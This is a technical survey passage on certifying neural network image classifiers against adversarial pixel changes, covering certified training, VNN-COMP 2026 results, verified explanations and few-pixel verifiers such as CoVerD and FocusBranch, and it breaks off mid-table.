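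The two-neuron network shows how changing weights can make IBP more accurate. If the second neuron becomes s₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.9, like the first, both neurons peak at the same inputs and IBP is exact. However, the true lowest margin at ε = 0.1 is now −0.1, so the network is no longer robust. To restore robustness, training has to find other weights that keep the margin high without relying on cancellation between neurons. This restriction is a plausible reason why certified training lowers clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images.

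Recent methods mix the two estimates. For example, CC-IBP computes the loss from the margins

(1 − λ)·(margin on the attacked image) + λ·(lower limit from IBP),

with λ between 0 and 1. A related method, MTL-IBP, mixes the two losses instead of the margins, and another, SABR, propagates a smaller box around an attacked image. These mixtures are not valid upper limits on the worst loss, so the finished network still needs a separate proof, usually by branching.

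De Palma and Melis et al. both train the certified network to imitate a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same design. De Palma's method matches the values just before the final layer. Melis et al. match the output probabilities instead, and report up to 5.40 percentage points more certified accuracy than from matching the pre-final-layer values in the same set-up. Imitation seems to help because the teachers have better clean accuracy than networks trained for certification.

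### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained with MTL-IBP, which the competition entry describes as state of the art. CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network. For each network, α,β-CROWN ran on 10,000 images for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
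| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 84% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 58% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 42% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Robustness to 8/255 reduces clean accuracy far more than robustness to 2/255 does. The network certified at 8/255 mislabels more than four in ten unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Still, the trade-off has improved a lot since Tjeng and colleagues verified networks with clean and certified accuracies of 60.9% and 49.8% at 2/255, and of 27.1% and 22.4% at 8/255.

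At 2/255, the wide network scores almost six points below the narrower one, but the time limit may account for the entire difference, and the wide network may be more robust. If every undecided image were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%.

The 66.04% and 35.49% may not be the highest scores on record, since Melis and colleagues also claim state-of-the-art results for their method. At 8/255, networks with a built-in limit on how fast their outputs can change may do better than ordinary ReLU networks, and they use a different kind of certificate.

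A single score also hides the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compares whole trade-off curves for several methods. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, plain IBP is among the best methods for high clean accuracy, while MTL-IBP and SABR are better for high certified accuracy. This qualifies the common view that plain IBP always sacrifices too much clean accuracy.

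### The 2026 competition

In VNN-COMP 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools, and the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 problems with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came a close second with 3,108.

The competition includes much larger networks than the early MNIST experiments did. Two of its CIFAR-100 networks have 17 and 19 convolutional layers and between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, with a time limit of 100 seconds per image. Another benchmark uses an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, and the number of pixels that can change ranges from one to all of them. Transformers are harder to bound because they contain more kinds of nonlinear function. The competition's two vision transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters,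 and their benchmark uses CIFAR-10 at ε = 1/255 with the same limit of 100 seconds per image.

A tool's success rate in the competition is not a certified accuracy. The organisers of the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks removed images that simple linear bounds could already certify. They also removed transformer problems on which an attack succeeded. The remaining problems are useful for comparing verifiers but are a poor guide to how robust the networks are on typical images.

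The SuperSimple entry gives a rough idea of how much branching contributes, because it runs an attack and then linear bounds with optimised slopes, without any branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, close to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs against the winner's 1,982. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor and took part in fewer benchmarks, which explains part of the difference.

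The organisers also tightened the rules on rounding. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that fell slightly outside the permitted inputs, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026 counterexamples had to satisfy the input limits exactly. Eight of the 13 tools still had at least one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that an independent program can check.

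### Differences between training seeds

Le and Cao trained MNIST networks with different random seeds and found that the best and worst certified scores were as much as 83 points apart. Each was a small four-layer residual network, and α,β-CROWN ran for up to five minutes per image.

The same experiment on detecting frost in photographs of Mars produced a smaller spread. The standard deviation was at most 11.8 points, compared with 28.9 on MNIST. The average certified share fell from 77.3% to 39.1% as ε rose from 0.0003 to 0.0009. Picking the best seed would also be less reliable on the Mars images. Le and Cao split their 100 test images into halves and compared the networks' scores on each. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.966 at every ε, but on the Mars images it fell as low as 0.311, so a network that did well on one half often did not on the other.

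Some of the spread could come from the verifier. It is more likely to run out of time on a network with more unstable ReLUs, which lowers the network's certified share even if its true robustness is the same. The certified shares alone do not separate differences in robustness from differences in how often the verifier times out.

### Bounds that link neurons

The triangle around a ReLU treats each neuron separately, so it allows combinations of values that no input produces. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) recovers some of the missing information without branching. A ReLU's input s and output z always satisfy z² = z·s, because z is either 0 or s. In the two-neuron example at ε = 0.1, the linear bound allows s₂ = 0.1 with z₂ = 0.15, which violates this equation.

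The method adds variables that stand for products, such as an input times a neuron's output. It uses the equation, along with inequalities between the products, to exclude some impossible combinations. To keep the problem small, it selects at most 32 products per hidden layer. A semidefinite program, which links all pairs at once, gives tighter bounds but is much slower.

| Method, MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons, ε = 0.1 | Certified accuracy | Minutes per image |
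|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 12.31% | not reported |
| Selected products | 52.31% | 0.31 |
| Semidefinite programming | 86.15% | 328.98 |

An attack left 90.00% of the images correctly classified, so most of the images that the linear method could not prove robust still withstood the attack. Maleki and colleagues also ran the three methods from least to most computation, passing only the undecided rival classes to the next method. With a faster semidefinite stage, this kept the accuracy at 86.15% and cut the time to 45 minutes.

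The advantage over α,β-CROWN is much smaller. On 300 MNIST images, with networks of 166,406 parameters, the new method's certified accuracy at ε = 0.1 ranged from 0.3 percentage points lower to 1.3 points higher, depending on how the network had been trained. On 200 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 2/255, with networks of 416,506 parameters, it was at most one point (two images) higher. α,β-CROWN ran on a graphics card with 12 GB of memory and had a limit of 120 seconds per property, while the new method averaged about 305 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, so α,β-CROWN might have closed the gap with equal time.

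The new method did need less memory. On two MNIST networks trained at ε = 0.1 and tested at ε = 0.15, it finished, while α,β-CROWN ran out of memory. However, it certified only 8.00% and 7.33% of the images. The attack had failed on 32.00% and 34.33%, so about a quarter of the images in each test remained undecided.

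## One image with a growing set of free pixels

A verifier can free some pixels of an image and hold the others at their original values. For a fixed network and image, the number k of free pixels can increase from one to all of them. A set of pixels is safe if no permitted change to them alters the label. Every subset of a safe set is also safe, so the share of k-pixel sets that are safe never increases with k.

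How quickly the share falls depends on the classifier. The linear models A and B from earlier take 100 pixels as input and have a margin of 2. Suppose the free pixels may take any value from 0 to 1. Model A spreads its weight evenly, so a set of free pixels is safe if and only if it contains at most 39 pixels. Model B has four heavy pixels, and a set is safe if it contains at most one of them.

| Free pixels, k | 2 | 10 | 20 | 39 | 40 | 50 |
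|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe sets, model A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Safe sets, model B | 99.9% | 95% | 82% | 49% | 47% | 31% |

An attacker who picks the right two pixels can break model B, even though B looks more robust than model A at k = 40. Random sets can easily miss this weakness because only six of the 4,950 possible pairs are unsafe for B. A sample of 500 random pairs would miss all six more than half the time.

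### Success rates of bound propagation

A verifier can draw random sets of k free pixels and count how many it proves safe for a neural network. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen measured this success rate on three networks, using one image per network and 500 random sets for each k from 1 to 200. Their baseline treats the k free pixels as one box and applies DeepPoly's linear bounds to it.

They also considered attackers who may change only t of the k free pixels, with t from 1 to 6. The verifier can then use the rule from linear classifiers and add up only the t largest contributions instead of all k. This method never had a lower success rate than the baseline, and it helped most when t was small or k was large.

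Another method uses a simpler convex set that contains the sparse one. It limits the total change to t full-range moves, but one pixel may account for all of that change by leaving its valid range. When k is large, this set has almost the same volume as the convex hull of the sparse set. Even so, the method's success rate was much lower for t above 1 and fell below the baseline's for t above 4.

For example, suppose the contributions are uneven, with one free pixel able to lower the margin by 1 and 99 others by 0.01 each. With t = 5, the five largest contributions add up to 1.04. The baseline adds all 100 contributions and gets 1.99, while the simpler set allows five times the largest contribution, which is 5.

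*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* uses measured success rates to choose its covering sets, which are groups of pixels such that every possible choice of t pixels lies within at least one group. It samples sets of up to 200 pixels, but takes fewer samples once several sizes have produced no proofs. According to the paper, sets with about a third of an image's pixels are unlikely to be robust.

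### Real losses and loose bounds

A falling success rate can mean that more sets are unsafe or that the bounds have become looser. Both happen in the two-neuron network from the previous section. The lowest margins at ε = 0.1 are as follows.

| Free inputs | True minimum | Linear bounds | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| x₂ only | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| x₁ only | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
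| Both | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.1 |

Freeing x₁ lowers the true minimum, which is a real loss of robustness. Freeing x₂ as well leaves the true minimum unchanged but lowers IBP's bound below zero.

In larger networks, a complete verifier can distinguish between the two causes. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen made this comparison for attackers who may change any one pixel. They used the first 100 test images of each dataset, including Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing. The linear bounds had to cover every one-pixel change in a single run.

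| Network | Correctly classified | Robust, by exact check | Proved by linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 98 | 95 | 36 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 97 | 94 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, medium convolutional | 86 | 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 70 | 61 | 0 |

On the large MNIST network, changing one pixel could change the label of only three correctly classified images, but the linear bounds failed to prove any of the other 94 robust, so almost all the failures came from loose bounds. The success rates for random sets have no exact count to compare with, so their fall as k grows may reflect both loose bounds and more images whose label can be changed.

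### Splitting the input range

A verifier can tighten its bounds by cutting the ranges of the free inputs into pieces and bounding each piece separately. In the two-neuron network with both inputs free, IBP's lower limit on the margin is 0.1 − w, where w is the width of the interval for x₂. The full interval has w = 0.2 and a limit of −0.1, so a single run cannot certify it. Cut into four equal pieces, each has w = 0.05 and a limit of 0.05, so four quick runs certify the whole interval. Cutting the range of x₁ instead would not help, because the piece with the largest values of x₁ would still have a limit of −0.1.

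Researchers often test verifiers on ACAS Xu, a family of small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Input splitting suits these networks because they have only five inputs, which describe the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Halving each input's range once gives 2⁵ = 32 boxes, and halving them all again gives 1,024. For k free inputs, one round of halving gives 2^k boxes, which is about a million for k = 20 and about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

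The verifier can cut only some of the inputs, but when many are free, cutting a few helps little. The neuron in the previous section adds up 784 pixels and can move by 0.39 in either direction. Halving the range of one pixel reduces that 0.39 by only 0.00025, so the verifier would have to cut all 784 pixels to halve the neuron's range this way.

Branching on a ReLU fixes the sign of its input in one split, however many pixels feed into it. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) uses ReLU branching because it works better when the input has many dimensions. Input splitting divides only the ranges of the free inputs. An MNIST image with five free pixels therefore has five ranges to split, the same number as an ACAS Xu network, although pixels that can vary from black to white may need finer splits.

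### Verified explanations

Instead of drawing sets at random, a verifier can search for one large safe set. The pixels outside it form a verified explanation: as long as they keep their values, the label cannot change when every other pixel moves by up to ε. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, build the safe set one pixel at a time:

1. Put the pixels in some order and start with an empty free set.
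2. Let the next pixel and all pixels already in the free set move by up to ε, and call a verifier.
3. If the verifier proves that the label cannot change, add the pixel to the free set. Otherwise, add it to the explanation.
4. Repeat until every pixel has a place.

An MNIST image takes 784 verifier calls. If the verifier is complete, no pixel in the explanation can be added to the final free set, because a pixel that failed the check with a smaller free set also fails with a larger one.

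The free set may still not be the largest possible, because it depends on the order in which pixels are tested. Suppose a linear classifier has a margin of 2, one pixel can lower it by 1.9, and four others can lower it by 0.4 each. If the 1.9 pixel is tested first, it becomes free and leaves a margin of only 0.1, so the explanation contains the other four. If those four are tested first, they all become free and the explanation contains only the 1.9 pixel.

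VeriX therefore starts with the pixels that least affect the predicted class's score. On MNIST at ε = 0.05, explanations averaged 180.6 pixels with this order, which left about 603 of the 784 pixels free to vary together. With a random order, they averaged 294.2 pixels. Wu and colleagues also ran the search on MNIST and GTSRB, a dataset of traffic sign photographs, using only linear bounds, without branching.

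| Dataset and ε | Explanation, complete verifier | Explanation, linear bounds only |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.05 | 180.6 pixels, 175 seconds | 330.8 pixels, 106 seconds |
| GTSRB, 0.005 | 357.0 pixels, 854 seconds | 385.2 pixels, 858 seconds |

On MNIST, the linear bounds missed about 150 pixels that could safely have been free. The gap is much smaller on GTSRB, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the smaller ε. The true free sets may be larger, because each call had a limit of 300 seconds and undecided pixels went into the explanation.

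The number of free pixels also depends on how much each one may change. For one image of a 0, all pixels could vary together at ε = 0.01, but at 0.05 some had to stay fixed. In MNIST explanations, the fixed pixels include black background pixels as well as parts of the digit, because white pixels in those places could make the digit look like another.

Wu and colleagues compare VeriX with Anchors, an earlier method that offers no proof. On MNIST, Anchors' explanations averaged 494.9 pixels, and only 37 of 100 kept their label through 1,000 tests that replaced the rest of the image with parts of other images. These tests are much harsher than a 5% change, so VeriX's guarantee does not imply that its own explanations would pass them.

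Later work tries to reduce the number of calls and the computation each one takes. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents VeriX+, which produces smaller explanations in less time. FaVeX, the algorithm of De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, first tries to free all the pixels at once. When a batch fails, it tries each half, and once a single pixel fails, it checks the remaining ones individually. It also reuses branches from earlier calls.

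On networks with about 230,000 ReLUs and a limit of 60 seconds per call, the standard search found no counterexamples even after hours on a single image. Its explanations therefore consisted of pixels on which the verifier had run out of time. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban propose listing such pixels separately as unknown and leaving them free in later calls. The verifier can then change more pixels when searching for a counterexample, so it can identify some pixels that do matter.

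They illustrate this on a breast cancer classifier with nine inputs. The standard search frees inputs 1 to 5 and 8, finds a counterexample for 6, and runs out of time on 7 and 9. The new search leaves 7 free but marks it as unknown, and then also finds counterexamples for 8 and 9, so its proven free set contains only inputs 1 to 5. Their definition requires that the verifier cannot prove the free set safe if any other input is added. The example seems to break this rule, because the standard search proved that input 8 can vary together with 1 to 5. On one MNIST image at ε = 0.25, however, the new search freed four more pixels than the standard search.

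### A separate ε for each pixel

A verified explanation allows each pixel to move by either ε or nothing. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, instead gave each input number its own limit ε_j and looked for the certified box with the largest volume. The volume is proportional to the product of the limits, so they maximised

log ε₁ + log ε₂ + … + log ε_d,

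subject to a positive lower bound on the margin. They computed that bound with linear bounds and IBP, keeping the tighter one at each neuron. Because it changes smoothly enough with the limits, gradient steps can show which ones to raise or lower. If the final box has no valid certificate, the algorithm shrinks all the limits by 1% at a time until it has one.

If we ignore the valid pixel range, the best limits for a linear classifier with margin m and no zero weights are ε_j = m/(d·|w_j|). Each input then uses an equal share of the margin. Model A's limits are all 0.2, the same as its uniform bound. In model B, the four heavy pixels also have a limit of 0.2, but the other 96 have zero weight and can take any value. This makes the box's volume about 10³⁸ times that of the uniform one, without reducing any pixel's limit.

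Liu and colleagues measured the gain on networks with three hidden layers. The table compares the uniform ε with the geometric mean of the separate limits, averaged over test images. Pixel intensities range from −1 to 1, so the values in the table are twice as large as they would be on the usual scale. SVHN contains colour photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset and training | Uniform ε | Mean of separate limits | Ratio |
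|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.0295 | 0.0349 | 1.18 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.0692 | 0.1678 | 2.43 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 0.0134 | 0.0141 | 1.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 0.0208 | 0.0306 | 1.47 |
| SVHN, ordinary | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | 3.27 |
| SVHN, adversarial | 0.0054 | 0.0281 | 5.20 |

The ratio of the volumes is this ratio raised to the power of the number of inputs. For an image with the average MNIST ratio, the separate limits make the volume about 10⁵⁷ times larger after ordinary training and about 10³⁰² times larger after adversarial training. These figures exaggerate the practical gain, since even the ratio of 1.05 on Fashion-MNIST makes the volume about 10¹⁷ times larger. The larger box may also fail to contain the uniform one, because some pixels may get less than the uniform ε so that others can get more. In that case, certifying the larger box does not rule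 out every attack that certifying the uniform box does.

The same pixels tend to have large limits in every image, as they do in a linear classifier, where the image affects the limits only through the margin. On MNIST networks with 300 neurons per layer, the average cosine similarity between two images' limits was 0.977 after ordinary training and 0.996 after adversarial training. A value of 1 means that the limits are proportional, and random patterns would score about 0.75.

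Liu and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks rely on fewer pixels. This is plausible, but the limits come from approximate bounds, so the limits for these networks may be larger partly because the networks are easier to bound.

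## A few arbitrary pixels, checked exactly with covering sets

An MNIST image has 2.4×10¹² sets of five pixels, and checking each one separately takes far too long. Letting all the pixels vary at once gives a region too large to prove safe. Exact verifiers instead let a few dozen pixels vary at a time, because a proof for 50 pixels also covers each of the 2,118,760 five-pixel sets among them.

### Covering designs

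A covering design is a list of blocks of k pixels such that any t pixels in the image lie together in at least one block. For seven pixels and t = 2, these seven blocks are enough:

{1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {1, 6, 7}, {2, 4, 6}, {2, 5, 7}, {3, 4, 7}, {3, 5, 6}.

Each of the 21 pairs appears in exactly one block, so no design with blocks of three could be smaller. More generally, a block of k pixels covers C(k, t) sets of t pixels, where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t items from n. A design for V pixels therefore has at least C(V, t)/C(k, t) blocks. The table gives this lower bound for five arbitrary pixels in a 28×28 image. Designs usually need more blocks because some sets appear in more than one block.

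| Pixels per block | Five-pixel sets in each block | Minimum number of blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2.4×10¹² |
| 10 | 252 | 9.7×10⁹ |
| 50 | 2.1 million | 1.15 million |
| 100 | 75 million | 32,000 |
| 200 | 2.5 billion | 960 |

Bigger blocks make the list shorter, but bound propagation proves them robust less often, as the success rates in the previous section showed. The list also grows with each extra pixel the attacker may change. With blocks of 100 pixels, its minimum length rises from about 32,000 at t = 5 to about 265,000 at t = 6.

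### Cover, verify, refine

In 2023 Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen built a complete verifier called Calzone on this idea. Deng and colleagues describe its method, which amounts to five steps:

1. Sample random blocks of many sizes, and record how often bound propagation proves them and how long each run takes.
2. Use these figures to choose a block size, and cover the image with blocks of that size.
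3. Free all the pixels in a block, hold the rest at their original values, and run bound propagation on the resulting box. If the proof succeeds, the block is finished.
4. If the proof fails, cover the block's own pixels with smaller blocks and check those instead.
5. If a block of only t pixels fails, solve it exactly by mixed-integer programming.

At every stage, each t-pixel set lies in a finished block or in one still to be checked, so the image has a certificate once no blocks remain. Any counterexample the solver finds in step 5 changes at most t pixels, so it is a real attack. The sampling in step 1 affects only the running time, so a poor estimate cannot invalidate a proof.

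A linear classifier with a margin of 2 can illustrate the procedure on the seven-pixel design. Suppose pixel 1 can lower the margin by 1.1, pixel 2 by 0.8, pixel 3 by 0.5, and each of the other four by 0.3. Together they can lower it by 3.6, so a single box around all seven cannot prove safety. Six of the seven blocks can lower the margin by at most 1.7, so they pass. The block {1, 2, 3} can lower it by 2.4, so it fails. The verifier then splits this block into its three pairs, which can lower the margin by 1.9, 1.6 and 1.3. All three pass, so the verifier has proved all 21 pairs safe in ten runs.

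The block {1, 2, 3} failed because changing all three pixels can flip the label, even though an attacker limited to two pixels cannot flip it. In a neural network, a block can also fail because the bounds are loose. Smaller blocks help with both problems. When a block has only t pixels, most ReLUs should be stable, which keeps the integer program small.

Calzone decides in advance how finely to split a failed block of each size. Let c(k) be the time for one run on a block of k pixels, p(k) the share of such blocks that it proves, and N(k, k′) the number of blocks of k′ pixels needed to cover one of k. In simplified form, the expected time for a block is

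T(k) = c(k) + (1 − p(k)) · N(k, k′) · T(k′).

Calzone starts from the smallest blocks and finds, for each k, the k′ that gives the lowest expected time. (The formula is simplified because blocks inside a failed block are more likely to fail than random ones.)

CoVerD, the 2024 verifier from *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, improves the initial cover by allowing blocks of different sizes. One way to get such a cover is to delete pixels from a design for a larger image. For example, deleting pixels 6 and 7 from the seven-pixel design leaves

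{1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {2, 4}, {2, 5}, {3, 4}, {3, 5},

which covers every pair of the remaining five. CoVerD considers several candidate covers, predicts the mix of block sizes in each, and uses the one with the lowest estimated time. It then refines failed blocks as Calzone does. Even so, a verification can take about a million runs of bound propagation.

### The convex hull of the sparse set

Calzone and CoVerD treat each block as a box, as if the attacker could change all its pixels at once. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen avoid this by working out the convex hull of the sparse set. Suppose pixel i starts at x_i and can take any value from a_i to b_i. They measure how far its altered value y_i has moved towards the end of that range:

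δ_i = (y_i − x_i)/(b_i − x_i) if y_i is above x_i,

δ_i = (x_i − y_i)/(x_i − a_i) if y_i is below x_i.

An unchanged pixel has δ_i = 0, and a pixel that moves to either end of its range has δ_i = 1. If the range is −1 to 1 and a pixel moves from 0.7 to 0.3, it moves 0.4 of a possible 1.7, so δ_i is 0.235. For a colour pixel, δ_i is the largest value among its channels.

The theorem says that the hull contains exactly those images in which every pixel stays within its range and

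δ₁ + … + δ_k ≤ t,

where k is the number of free pixels. The inequality alone describes a shape like an L1 ball (a limit on the total change), but stretched by a different amount in each direction. The hull is the part of this shape that lies inside the box of valid images.

The hull lies inside the intersection because every image with at most t altered pixels satisfies both conditions, and both conditions describe convex sets. For the other half of the proof, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen show that every corner of the intersection belongs to the sparse set. Suppose a corner had some δ_i strictly between 0 and 1. If the sum is below t, pixel i can change slightly in either direction without leaving the intersection. If the sum is exactly t, which is a whole number, a second pixel must also have a fractional δ, and both pixels can change slightly so that one δ rises by as much as the other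 falls. In both cases the corner would be the midpoint of two other images in the intersection, which is impossible for a corner. So every δ at a corner is 0 or 1, and at most t of them are 1.

### Top-t bounds in a network

The rule for linear classifiers, which adds up the t largest contributions, is also exact over the hull, because a linear function has the same minimum over a set and over its hull. Chiang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues had already, separately, used this top-t rule in bound propagation for greyscale images with values from 0 to 1. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen extended it to colour images and arbitrary ranges.

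In a network, the verifier applies the rule whenever it turns a linear bound into a number, for the hidden neurons as well as for the margin. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen illustrate this with a small network that has three inputs and two hidden neurons:

n₁ = 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃, n₂ = −4y₁ + 2y₂ + 3y₃,

output = 2·max(n₁, 0) − max(n₂, 0) + 8.

The inputs start at −0.3, 0 and 0.65. The attacker may change two of them to any values from −1 to 1, and the aim is to prove that the output never becomes negative.

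On the original input n₂ is 3.15. The inputs can raise it by at most 2.8, 2 and 1.05 respectively. A box allows all three increases, which gives 9, while the top-2 rule allows only the largest two, which gives 7.95. The same calculation for the other limits leads to these ranges:

| Set used for the bounds | n₁ | n₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | −12 to 12 | −9 to 9 | −1 to 32 |
| L1-like shape without the box | −19.15 to 9.95 | −7.25 to 8.75 | −0.75 to 34.60 |
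| Sparse set, by the top-2 rule | −10.6 to 9.55 | −7 to 7.95 | 0.05 to 31.15 |

The term with n₁ is never negative, so the output is at least 8 minus the largest possible n₂. The box allows n₂ to reach 9, which gives a lower limit of 8 − 9 = −1 and doesn't prove that the output stays positive. The top-2 rule reduces the largest n₂ to 7.95, so the output is at least 8 − 7.95 = 0.05 and must stay positive.

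In this example the top-2 limit is exact. Setting the first input to −1 and the second to 1 makes n₁ negative and n₂ equal to 7.95, so the output falls to 0.05. If the third input also moves, from 0.65 to 5/7, the output drops to about −0.14. The box allows all three changes, so no verifier could have proved it safe, however tight its bounds.

The L1-like shape gives a limit of 8 − 8.75 = −0.75, so it proves nothing either.

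### Why the top-t bound is not enough alone

A top-t proof over a whole image covers the entire hull, which includes many images that the attacker cannot produce. In the hull for t = 1, one pixel can go all the way to the end of its range, or ten pixels can each go a tenth of the way. In the hull for t = 5, all 784 pixels can each go up to 5/784 of the way. For an MNIST image with only black and white pixels, a top-5 proof therefore also implies robustness to changes of up to 0.006 in every pixel.

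This makes it harder to prove few-pixel robustness in a single run. If the network gives any image in the hull a different label, the proof must fail, even if every image in the sparse set keeps the original label. Looser bounds on the ReLUs cause further failures.

Both problems help explain the one-pixel results in the previous section, where the top-t bound verified only 36 of 95 robust images on a small convolutional MNIST network and none of 61 on a CIFAR-10 network. On an adversarially trained small MNIST network of the same kind, it verified 57 of 93. To cover larger t and other convolutional networks, a verifier has to split the sparse set into smaller parts.

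Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen therefore applied the top-t bound within each of CoVerD's blocks. The verifier can then prove larger blocks, so it needs fewer. They compared this version with the original at the largest t from earlier CoVerD experiments for each network. Each run had eight GPUs and up to five hours per image, and they repeated every experiment with three random seeds.

| Network | t | Speed-up on robust images |
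|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 4 | 4.68 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 5 | 7.07 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial training | 6 | 5.89 |
| MNIST, medium convolutional | 5 | 3.00 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 3 | 1.24 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional | 5 | 3.17 |
| Fashion-MNIST, medium convolutional | 4 | 2.96 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 3 | 1.45 |

The gains were smallest on the large MNIST network and on CIFAR-10. Deng and colleagues report that the bounds there are so loose that verification relies heavily on integer programming even at three pixels. Better block bounds can't save much time if most of the work happens after verifying the blocks has failed. For images that were not robust, the new version was sometimes slightly slower, but only where both versions finished within minutes.

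### Focus sets and levels

In CoVerD, a block must contain every pixel the attacker changes. FocusBranch, a verifier by Deng and colleagues, relaxes this requirement. Each of its nodes has a focus set S of pixels and a level l. The node contains every attack that changes at most t pixels in total, with at most t − l of them outside S.

For example, take an image with eight pixels, t = 4, S = {1, 3, 7, 8} and l = 2. An attack on pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6 belongs to this node because only two of them are outside S. An attack on pixels 2, 4, 5 and 7 does not belong because three of them are outside.

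At level 0, a node is the whole sparse set. At level t, all the changed pixels must be in S, so the node is the same as a block in CoVerD with the top-t bound. The levels in between, which are new, fix where some of the changed pixels are and let the others be anywhere in the image.

The top-t rule needs a small change to bound a linear function over a node. The verifier first takes the l largest contributions in S, then the t − l largest among the remaining pixels. In the seven-pixel linear example, the rule for t = 2 gives a drop of 1.1 + 0.8 = 1.9 over the whole sparse set. For the node with S = {4} and l = 1, the drop is 0.3 + 1.1 = 1.4, because one of the two changes must go to pixel 4, which has little influence.

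If the bound fails to prove a node safe, FocusBranch splits the node by one of two rules:

- If S has more than l pixels, cover S with smaller focus sets so that any l pixels of S lie together in at least one of them. The level stays the same. In the eight-pixel example, {1, 3, 7, 8} at level 2 becomes {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8}.
- If S has exactly l pixels, create one new node for each pixel outside S by adding that pixel to S and raising the level by one. In the same example, {1, 3} at level 2 becomes six nodes at level 3.

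When S has exactly t pixels and the level is t, neither rule applies, and the verifier solves the node by integer programming. The new nodes always cover the old one exactly, so proving them all safe proves the old one safe.

Intermediate levels can make the list much shorter. With blocks of 15 pixels, covering all five-pixel sets in an MNIST image takes at least 800 million blocks. At level 3, the focus sets only need to cover all three-pixel sets, and about 176,000 focus sets of 15 pixels might be enough. But each node is harder to prove, because two of the five changed pixels can be anywhere in the image.

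The rule that adds pixels also lets one proof eliminate many cases. At level 1, a node with a single pixel in S contains every attack that changes this pixel and up to t − 1 others. Once the verifier has proved this node safe, it can ignore the pixel. Suppose it proves 700 of the 784 level-1 nodes of an MNIST image safe. Any remaining attack can change only pixels among the other 84, which leaves 3,486 pairs to check at level 2 instead of 306,936. FocusBranch applies this at every level and drops a node as soon as it has proved safe any node formed by removing one pixel from that node's S.

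### Choosing where to start

FocusBranch can start at any level from 0 to t, and its planner chooses the starting level for each image. The planner samples nodes at every level with focus sets of up to 200 pixels, then estimates how often the bound proves them and how long a run takes. It uses these estimates to predict the total time for each starting level and picks the level with the shortest time.

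For the rule that adds pixels, the planner also needs to know how many nodes will be left at each level. Its estimate for level l is

C(V, l) · (1 − p)²,

where p is the share of safe nodes at the level below. At level 2 this makes sense, because a pair of pixels remains only if the nodes for both pixels failed. At higher levels more than two earlier nodes must fail. Deng and colleagues admit that the formula is inaccurate but say that it works in practice.

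Random sampling can also miss rare failures. If 800 sampled nodes are all safe, the planner might choose very large focus sets, even though a few dangerous combinations of pixels will later force it to split those sets repeatedly. FocusBranch therefore first runs a quick search that follows the nodes with the worst bounds from level to level. If the search finds unproved nodes at a level where the planner may use covering designs, FocusBranch limits the average size of focus sets in the initial cover to 15 pixels.

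The planner also smooths its estimates by fitting a curve in which the safe share never rises as the focus set grows. Without smoothing, several sizes could appear 100% safe, and tiny differences in running time would determine the plan. Timing noise can still affect the plan, so repeated runs may verify slightly different sets of images.

### Results for three to six pixels

Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch on 11 networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with 100 images per network and a limit of 30 minutes per image. They first ran the attack program σ-zero and excluded every image for which it found an attack within the pixel budget. The remaining images, which they call candidates, may be robust or may have attacks that σ-zero didn't find.

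| Changed pixels, t | Candidates | Verified by FocusBranch | Verified by CoVerD with top-t |
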